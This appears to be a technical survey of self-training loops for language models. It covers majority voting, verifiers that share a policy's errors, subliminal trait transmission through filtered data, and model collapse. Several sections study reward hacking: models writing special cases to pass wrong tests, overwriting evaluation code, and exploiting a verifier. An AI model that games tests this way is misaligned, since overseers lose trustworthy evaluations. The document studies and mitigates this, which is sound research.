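A majority vote replaces the missing answer key with the policy's own opinion. Suppose that on some questions the policy is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. The wrong answer wins a vote of 15 with probability

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{15-k}\approx 0.79.$$

Voting has raised the share of wrong labels from 60% to 79%, and 101 votes would raise it to about 98%.

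Overall accuracy may not show that majority voting has made the labels worse on questions the policy usually gets wrong. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the policy is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. A majority vote over 15 independent samples raises accuracy on the easier half to 99.6% and lowers it on the harder half to 21%. Average accuracy only rises from 60% to 60.4%, while the policy's mistakes on the harder half become more entrenched.

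Each vote is a separate random draw, so for any one question the votes really are independent. Across questions they are correlated, because one wrong vote is a sign of a question that attracts wrong votes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two votes' errors, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Here $\rho$ is 1/6, so 15 votes are worth 4.5, and no number of votes is worth more than 6.

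A separate verifier has the same problem if it makes the same mistakes as the policy. Suppose 20% of the policy's answers are wrong, and the verifier accepts 80% of the right ones. If it accepts 20% of the wrong ones, about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones because it makes the same mistakes, 20% of the accepted answers are still wrong, and filtering has only reduced the amount of data.

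Li, Sun and Deng point out that independent noise cancels out over many updates while a consistent bias accumulates. They recommend a verifier that doesn't change along with the policy, and mention a judge that trained repeatedly on its own verdicts until it rejected nearly everything. But a fixed verifier can still share the policy's bias, and will then make the same mistake in every round.

One way to detect mistakes shared by the policy and the verifier is to give the verifier wrong answers from the policy and equally wrong answers from an unrelated model. If the verifier accepts more of the policy's answers, its errors are correlated with the policy's. Running code or checking a result by a different calculation usually helps more than another vote, because these methods fail for different reasons than the models do.

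### Treating its own actions as evidence

Experts often know something that the policy can't see, and their actions reveal it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose, it correctly picks a box at random. But it then predicts a prize with certainty, when the true probability is 50%, because the opened box held the prize in every recording.

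Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what happens next. When an expert acts, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The middle factor is there because the expert chose $a$ knowing $\theta$. The model didn't know $\theta$, so its choice contains no information about it, and the factor has to go:

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

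The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the action is an intervention, imposed on the situation from outside. The model can still learn from the action's results.

Ortega and colleagues also simulate a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries arm 3 first and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, its probability that arm 3 is best falls from 20% to 8%. If it treats the pull as the expert's choice, the probability rises to 33%, because the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm, and this outweighs the loss, which is a third as likely if arm 3 is best.

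In one run with this mistake, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times and arm 1 was the best. A second run also favoured a wrong arm, and a third found the best one. With interventions, all three runs moved towards the best arm. Three runs of each kind illustrate the mechanism but are too few to estimate how often it does harm.

The same thing could happen in software repair. A programmer who opens a file usually has a reason to suspect it. A model trained on programmers' sessions may open a file on a guess, then treat that choice as evidence that the bug is there. An engineer can test for this by making the model open a random file, withholding the contents, and checking whether the model then assigns a higher probability to the bug being in that file.

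Unlike the shift that DAgger was designed to fix, the error remains even with more demonstrations and a model flexible enough to predict the expert perfectly. The remedy still resembles DAgger. The policy's action stays in the history, an expert who knows $\theta$ supplies the action they would have taken, and only the expert's action enters the loss. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. Lauffer and colleagues used the same structure when they masked the student's turns.

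Doing this from recordings alone was an open problem when they wrote. Once the policy departs from a recording, the rest of that recording no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the policy's action may come from a situation with a different $\theta$. The problem matters little if observations soon reveal the hidden fact, for instance when a failing test shows which line is faulty.

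### Traits that pass through a filter

Filtering training data relies on the assumption that only the properties the filter checks matter in what the model learns. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found a counterexample. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling it to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that wasn't a plain list in the right format, which removed 23% to 38% of the answers, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model as the teacher (GPT-4.1 nano), on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu,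 2026).

Cloud and colleagues found similar effects with code and written reasoning. A teacher with broadly harmful behaviour also passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. Transmission required the teacher and student to share a base model or to behave very similarly.

The zero-gradient result helps explain how this is possible. The teacher here is the student's own network with an extra prompt $c$, so the expected gradient is

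$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s,c)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

which is generally not zero if the prompt changes the numbers even slightly. The student adjusts its parameters to reproduce those slight changes, and the same parameters affect what it writes about animals. Self-training is exposed to this because teacher and student usually share a base model. Zelikman and colleagues, for example, restarted from the original model in every round, so a trait that appeared in one round could reach the next fresh copy through filtered text.

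#### Replications and objections

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. It was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. But Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers chose those animals *less* often than the control.

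They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from neutral ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and they concluded that the two sets can't be meaningfully separated, which is true of individual samples. But if the small edge over chance is real and the scores are roughly normal, the average scores of two sets of 10,000 samples would differ by about seven standard errors. Comparing whole datasets may therefore detect what a sample-by-sample filter can't, if there is clean data to compare with.

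Natural language can carry traits too. Gisler and colleagues had animal-loving teachers paraphrase 1,000 given sentences, and discarded any paraphrase that a judge found even slightly unfaithful. Compared with students of a neutral teacher, students' preference for their teacher's favorite animal rose by 19.1 points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the effect for owls wasn't statistically significant. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in all eight new tasks it tried, and proposed a method for detecting and preventing it.

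Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise the sharpest objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They found that the effect depends on the rank of the LoRA update, which limits how complex a change training can make. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training, and afterwards in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Across their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student's figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed the prompt it had trained with.

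These results show that the effect is fragile, but calling it an "artifact" understates its importance, because LoRA is a very common way to fine-tune models. The original experiments also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method isn't public.

Because the trait's expression depends on the prompt, a test that doesn't show it under one prompt doesn't prove that it is gone. Vo and colleagues passed an owl preference through ten successive students, and the last ones still mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers. They never mentioned owls without the usual system prompt, but their internal activations still showed a shift in the teachers' direction on every test prompt. Adding one such student's shift to the base model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt.

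Reinforcement learning can also transmit traits. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model has a trait and scores the student's answers. The trait spreads to the student through the covariance between those scores and the student's own preference. The paper found transmission in 17 of 48 experimental designs, including some where the student wrote only numbers.

#### Removing the tokens that carry the trait

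Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the effect to "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Masking these tokens largely suppressed the effect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise found that about 70% of the difference in likelihood between biased and neutral prompts came from five tokens per sequence.

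Finding these tokens requires other teachers with known preferences, and an engineer who doesn't know what to look for won't have them. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, therefore tested methods that use gradients to estimate how much each token contributes to a given behaviour. With the best method, the top 10% of tokens produced as much of a Qwen student's preference for dogs as the full dataset did. The method worked less well for elephants, and removing whole samples was unreliable across models. An engineer using these methods also needs to know which behaviour to trace. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated the data and testing that model directly, which is simpler but still depends on testing for the right trait.

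### Honest answers from a prompt that encouraged cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the unwanted content is partly visible. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test case was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by cheating with a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt encouraged this, and the model did it in 28% of its answers.

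Azarbal and colleagues then built a training set with no cheating. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones with a judge model, and checked many by hand, finding two or three cheating answers that the judge had missed. This left 146 samples. They fine-tuned the model on these without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating. The model then cheated significantly more often on new problems from the same source than it had before training. When they kept the original system prompt during training, cheating decreased.

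The labels were perfect only for the final programs. Half of the written reasoning mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training on such reasoning can increase cheating. For example, suppose the model plans to pass the tests in 10% of answers under a neutral prompt and 60% under the leading one, and that 45% of these plans end in cheating. After the cheating answers are filtered out, 45% of the remaining samples still contain the plan. If the model learns to plan that often, and 45% of its plans still end in cheating, its cheating rises from 4.5% to about 20%. To keep cheating at 4.5%, training would also have to reduce the share of plans that end in cheating to 10%.

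This would also fit the results for other models. The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often. In every model, though, leaving out the system prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. Because the effect carried over to different models, Azarbal and colleagues conclude that it isn't purely subliminal.

Azarbal and coauthors tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think the mechanism explains cheating in today's leading models. Several readers asked for a version of the experiment that trains on the programs without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible. Azarbal agreed it would be valuable, but the post doesn't include it.

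The mechanism can also work in the other direction. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on them under prompts that permit it. This kept models from learning to write special cases for wrong tests or to overwrite the code that evaluated their answers. In one experiment, a judge picked the best of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 mini by a measure that was easy to exploit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winners taught the model to exploit such measures, and changing the prompts as described prevented this. An engineer still has to decide what the prompts should discourage, although the post argues that even a vague target such as "misbehavior" may be enough.

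## Repeating generation, selection and training

Many of the methods in the earlier sections run in rounds, with each round's policy generating the data for the next. Improvements can accumulate this way, but so can small losses. If each round removes 5% of the remaining variety in a policy's answers, ten rounds remove about 40%. A verifier's mistakes can also spread, because the policy learns to produce whatever the verifier accepts.

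### Stable and optimal policies

A loop that has stopped changing has not necessarily found a good policy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that influence the data they later train on. Write $D(\theta)$ for the data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss. A stable model and an optimal model satisfy

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}[\ell(z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

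The stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining doesn't change it. The optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it would produce.

Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each further percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the chance of heads. A forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps retraining moves to 60%, then 63%, then 63.9%, and settles at 64.3%, where the forecast matches the chance of heads. But a forecast of 75% has the lowest expected squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccurate forecast adds to it. A lower loss on self-produced data can therefore mean that the data has become easier to predict.

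Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data responds weakly enough to the model. Let $\beta$ measure the smoothness of the loss, $\gamma$ its minimum curvature, and $\varepsilon$ how far the data can move per unit change in the parameters. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges if this ratio is below 1. Otherwise it may oscillate. For example, if every driver avoids a road because heavy traffic is forecast, the next forecast is for an empty road, and the drivers return. The stable and optimal models are also close together if the data responds weakly and the loss is strongly curved, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that they can otherwise be far apart. The loss of a deep network doesn't have the required curvature, so neither guarantee applies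 directly.

Suppose a small network can learn to drive well near the centre of the lane or near the edge, but not both. If it currently drives near the edge, its new recordings come from there, and retraining on them makes it better at driving there. The loop can settle near the edge even if a policy that kept to the centre would make fewer mistakes. Stability is even weaker evidence that a policy is good when the policy supplies its own labels, because training any policy on its own unfiltered output leaves it unchanged, apart from sampling noise.

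### How refitting loses variety

Sampling noise is enough to cause a gradual decline. Suppose someone fits a normal distribution to 100 samples by maximum likelihood, draws 100 new samples from the fitted distribution, and repeats. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is slightly too small on average, so after $t$ rounds with $n$ samples each,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t\sigma_0^2.$$

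After 100 rounds, $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$ of the variance remains on average. Most runs keep less, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average. The median run keeps about 13%.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at 100% of its original value. But the median run still keeps only about 36% after 100 rounds, and the variance of almost every run eventually falls to zero. For this reason, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge collapse by the probability that a single run loses its diversity. This probability is more relevant than the average to a developer, who trains only one sequence of models.

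Rare outcomes disappear in a similar way. If one is missing from a round's samples by chance, a model that only copies the observed frequencies can never produce it again.

How long this takes depends on the amount of data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for such a frequency-copying model, the expected number of rounds until only one outcome is left is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution. With something like a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the loss. But a policy that trains on its own answers may draw only a few per prompt. If it has two equally good solutions to a problem and each round exactly copies their frequencies in eight samples, one solution disappears after about ten rounds on average. Neural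 networks share what they learn between prompts, which should slow this down.

### Replacing or accumulating data

Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the term to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In their main analysis, each model trains only on samples from the one before, a setup that later papers call the replace regime. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead kept the original data and added each round's samples to it. They found that test error then no longer grew without limit.

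With normal distributions, we can calculate the difference. If every round adds $n$ samples to the pool, the new ones make up only $1/t$ of the data in round $t$, and the expected loss of variance falls from $1/n$ to $1/(nt^2)$. These losses have a finite total, so the variance levels off at

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{nt^2}\right)=\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

of its original value, which is 98.4% for $n=100$. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, attribute this result to Kazdan and colleagues. The share of real data in the pool still falls towards zero, so stability doesn't require a fixed proportion of it.

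Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the replace regime is a poor model of pre-training, since existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. Self-training is closer to the replace regime. STaR, for example, fine-tunes the original model on only the latest round's reasoning, although the original parameters preserve some of what that data leaves out. CUA-Master, however, accumulates verified trajectories from every round.

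Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in test error, error that grows without limit, shrinking variance and the loss of rare data. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it wasn't, because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that future models will lose some rare data but won't become useless. Some of that group also worked on the accumulation paper, but their distinction between these two outcomes is still useful, because a policy's average test error can stay flat while it forgets how to handle a rare emergency.

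Models can also train on one another's outputs. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model collapses if a chain of training data connects it to a model without a stable source. A model that trains only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its sources are stable. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that stability also depends on how much synthetic data each model uses and on loops in which models train on each other's outputs. Exchanging data tends to make the models more alike.

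### Filtering in every round

Selection can remove variety much faster than sampling noise. Keeping only the central half of a normal distribution leaves 14% of its variance after one round:

$$1-\frac{2c\,\phi(c)}{0.5}\approx 0.14, \qquad c\approx 0.674,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $c$ the distance from the centre that contains half the samples. If the next model fits a normal distribution to what is left and the filter again keeps the central half, 2% remains. If the filter instead keeps the limits from the first round, 9.8% remains, because most of the new samples already fall inside them.

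The same distinction applies to language models. If a policy perfectly matched the distribution of answers accepted by a fixed test, all its answers would pass, so filtering them again would change nothing. Its KL divergence from the starting policy would stay at $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the first round's acceptance rate. Keeping only the best 10% of each round's answers, by contrast, rejects 90% of them however good they have become. With a score that ranks all answers without ties, each round adds 2.3 nats to the KL divergence.

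### Moving towards the verifier's estimate

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse what happens when the verifier is useful but imperfect. Their main model is a linear regression, $y=x^\top\theta^\star+\text{noise}$, where $\theta^\star$ contains the true coefficients. The verifier has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts a synthetic pair if

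$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\|x\|+\sigma_c.$$

The parameter $r$ sets how strict the verifier is, $\sigma_c$ allows for noise, and the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias. The learner observes only which pairs pass.

In the simplest version, the learner estimates a single mean from $n_0$ real measurements, generates new ones around that estimate, and averages the $n_1$ that pass. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared error changes from $1/n_0$ to approximately

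$$\frac{v}{n_1}+\frac{v^2}{n_0}+b^2,$$

apart from a small cross-term. $v$ is the share of the variance that the filter leaves, and $b$ is how far the filter shifts the average. The first term becomes negligible with enough synthetic data. The second is smaller than the original error because $v$ is below 1. Filtering therefore helps if it reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias.

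Suppose a learner starts with 100 real measurements, which give an expected squared error of 0.0100, and a verifier accepts synthetic values within 0.674 of its own estimate. With plenty of synthetic data, each round moves the learner about 86% of the way to the verifier's estimate. If that estimate is exactly right, one round reduces the error to 0.0002. If it is off by 0.11, one round reduces the error to 0.0091, but a second round with the same verifier raises it to 0.0116, which is worse than before any filtering, and further rounds bring it to 0.0121.

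Yi and colleagues prove that the learner converges to $\theta_c$ if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the value the learner converges to. The verifier also has to reject errors in both directions. If it rejects only values above some threshold, the estimate has no fixed point and drifts downwards indefinitely, though ever more slowly. By the same logic, a filter that rejects only answers that are too long could make a policy's answers shorter in every round.

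#### Digits and news summaries

Their image experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They first trained a small image generator on 500 real images. The strongest verifier, a classifier that distinguishes real digits from generated ones, was trained with 60,000 real images. In each round, they kept the 10% of new images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. The main measure was FID, the Fréchet distance between features of generated and real images, where lower is better. After 40 rounds, the best generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Image quality fell severely when they retrained without filtering, and it plateaued early or declined with weaker verifiers.

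Results were less favourable on the negative evidence lower bound, which measures how poorly a generator accounts for held-out images. It improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, reaching about 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. The number of samples added per round (5,000, 30,000 or 50,000) affected the speed of improvement but hardly changed the final value, as the theory predicts. When the generator itself started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved FID. This suggests that the earlier gains came from real images that only the verifier had seen.

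Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on 12.5% of XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept for retraining the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Scores on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, whereas retraining without the filter left them near the starting score. The filter needed a human summary of every training article, so the model could have been trained on those summaries directly, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison.

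### Selecting against a narrow reference

Yi and colleagues' theory assumes that the noise in the synthetic data has a fixed size, so it can't account for a loss of diversity. Qiao and colleagues let the variance change. They consider organisations, such as hospitals, that can't share records. Each hospital therefore selects synthetic records that resemble those of its own patients, and may mistake a valid record of a rare disease for a bad sample.

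Their theory assumes that each round keeps a fixed share of the samples, namely those closest to some target, and adds them to all the earlier data. They prove that the mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, even though the real data stays in the pool. The decline follows a power law,

$$\text{variance after } t \text{ rounds}=O(t^{-\psi}),$$

where $\psi$ is larger for stricter selection. The proof requires the model to start fairly close to the target.

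Keeping the central half shows why accumulation is no longer enough. In round $t$, the new samples make up $1/(t+1)$ of the pool and have only 14% of the current variance, so the variance falls by a fraction $0.86/(t+1)$. Without selection, the losses shrink like $1/t^2$ and have a finite total. Losses that shrink like $1/t$ do not. The table gives the expected share of the original variance that remains, with 100 samples per round in the first two rows and unlimited samples in the last two:

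| Data and selection | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, no selection | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Accumulate, no selection | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Replace, keep the central half | 14% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Accumulate, keep the central half | 57% | 14% | 2% |

Accumulation therefore slows the collapse considerably. It takes 100 rounds to lose as much variance as replacement loses in two.

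Qiao and colleagues tested this with image generators. They divided real images among ten parties so that each party's collection was heavily skewed, generated four times as many images as they needed, and kept a quarter. The selected images went into a growing pool, from which they drew each round's training set. After ten rounds the results were as follows, where recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generator covers:

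| Selection | FID, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-10 | FID, STL-10 | FID, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to cluster centres | 102 | 0.40 | 89 | 87 |
| Closest to the average real image | 116 | 0.35 | 111 | 87 |
| Matching the real covariance | 115 | 0.47 | 131 | 92 |
| Shared reference | 85 | 0.57 | 69 | 75 |
| Scores from all parties | 71 | 0.58 | 65 | 69 |

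On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which contain many kinds of object, two of the three standard methods had a worse FID than random selection. All three beat random selection on CelebA, which contains only faces, probably because even a skewed set of faces resembles the rest. The standard methods also reduced collapse when every party had a representative sample, so the damage came from the narrow references. The pool excluded the original training images, so the experiment doesn't test the simplest remedy, which is to keep real data in every round.

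The last two rows are the proposed remedies. Both score a synthetic image by how much closer the generated set would be to a reference without it, measured by how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The parties exchange intermediate points instead of raw data. In one version, each party contributes its own scores, and the selection rewards covering all parties. In the other, the parties build one shared reference, the Wasserstein barycentre, which they can reuse when the synthetic data changes.

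A barycentre averages positions, so it may lie where there is no data. If one hospital treats only 10-year-olds and another only 70-year-olds, the barycentre of their patients' ages is 40. A pooled dataset would contain both groups. This may be why the separate scores gave a better FID on all three datasets.

### Preferences and tight thresholds

Selection by preference also narrows a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which people choose their favourite generated samples and the next model trains on those. According to Yi and colleagues' summary, the model converges to the samples with the highest reward and loses its diversity. Suppose two styles of picture start out equally common, and people are 10% more likely to keep the first. After 50 rounds, the ratio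 is $1.1^{50}\approx 117$ to 1.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows a similar drift on CIFAR-10, where the share of aeroplanes, the most preferred class, kept rising. It also reports that when an attacker manipulated the choices, adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent the damage.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, ask how strict a verifier should be if it is centred on the truth. In their regression model, a trained estimator generates answers with added noise of size $\tilde\sigma$, and the verifier accepts those within $\delta$ of the correct value. Some noise helps because it moves some answers closer to the truth than the estimator's own prediction, and the verifier keeps those. Without noise, the verifier can keep only questions that the estimator already answers well, and training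 on them improves it little.

If $\delta$ is well below $\tilde\sigma$ and enough samples pass, retraining all the parameters multiplies the squared error inherited from the original estimator by a factor of order $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4$, so this error shrinks geometrically over repeated rounds. But a tighter threshold leaves fewer samples. When training updates only some of the parameters, the total error can fall and then rise as the threshold tightens. Like Yi and colleagues' theory, this result is for linear regression, so it suggests what to vary in an experiment but doesn't give settings for a language model.

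### A procedure for each round

Before the first round, an engineer should set aside human-written test data that will never be used for training or selection. The starting policy, the verifier and the human-written training data should also stay fixed. It helps to store a few hundred answers that an expert has marked right or wrong. If the verifier's verdicts on these answers change, the verifier has changed, as Li, Sun and Deng's self-trained judge did.

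Each round then has six steps:

1. Sample the same number of answers to every prompt, with the same sampling settings as before.
2. Apply the fixed verifier and record the acceptance rate for each prompt.
3. Have an expert check random samples of the accepted and the rejected answers.
4. Train on the human-written data together with the accepted answers.
5. Measure accuracy and loss on the human-written test data, diversity, and the KL divergence from the starting policy.
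6. Compare the results with earlier rounds, and keep the previous checkpoint until the new one passes.

Step 4 doesn't specify how many older synthetic samples to keep. The results on collapse support accumulating them, while Chen, Razin and colleagues' experiments on forgetting support using fresh ones. A reasonable compromise is to keep all the human-written data and a sample of older answers alongside the new ones, but the best proportions need testing.

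An engineer can measure diversity by counting the distinct correct solutions to each prompt, or by calculating the share of prompts solved at least once in many attempts. For images, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) pass each generation of images through the first model's encoder and measure how well its internal features separate different kinds of image (*Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*). The separation got worse over successive generations when each model trained only on the previous one's output. The measure is less informative for batches that mix real and generated images.

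| Reading | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rises, but accuracy on human-written tests falls | The policy is learning the verifier's mistakes | Stop and repair the verifier |
| The expert finds more errors among accepted answers | The same, or a change in the prompts | Stop, and discard the affected rounds |
| The verifier rejects many valid but unusual answers | The reference or test is too narrow | Broaden it before continuing |
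| Some prompts have no accepted answers | The policy can't solve them | Add expert demonstrations or hints |
| Single-attempt accuracy rises, but fewer prompts are solved in many attempts | Loss of variety | Add fresh human data and replace ranking with a fixed test |
| KL divergence keeps rising after acceptance levels off | Changes that the filter doesn't require | Return to an earlier checkpoint and draw fresh samples |
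| Nearly every answer passes and test accuracy is flat | Nothing left to learn from these prompts | Stop, or find harder prompts |

With a fixed yes-or-no test, the KL divergence should level off near the average of $-\log Z$ over the prompts, where $Z$ is each prompt's acceptance rate in the first round. If it rises much higher, something other than the test may be changing the policy, such as repeated training on a small sample.

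Small changes between rounds may be due to chance. With 500 test questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. If an expert finds 5 errors in 100 accepted answers in one round and 10 in the next, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. Before acting on a change that small, an engineer should check more answers or wait to see the same trend over several rounds. A single confirmed case of the policy exploiting the verifier is enough reason to act, because the next round may make the exploit common.
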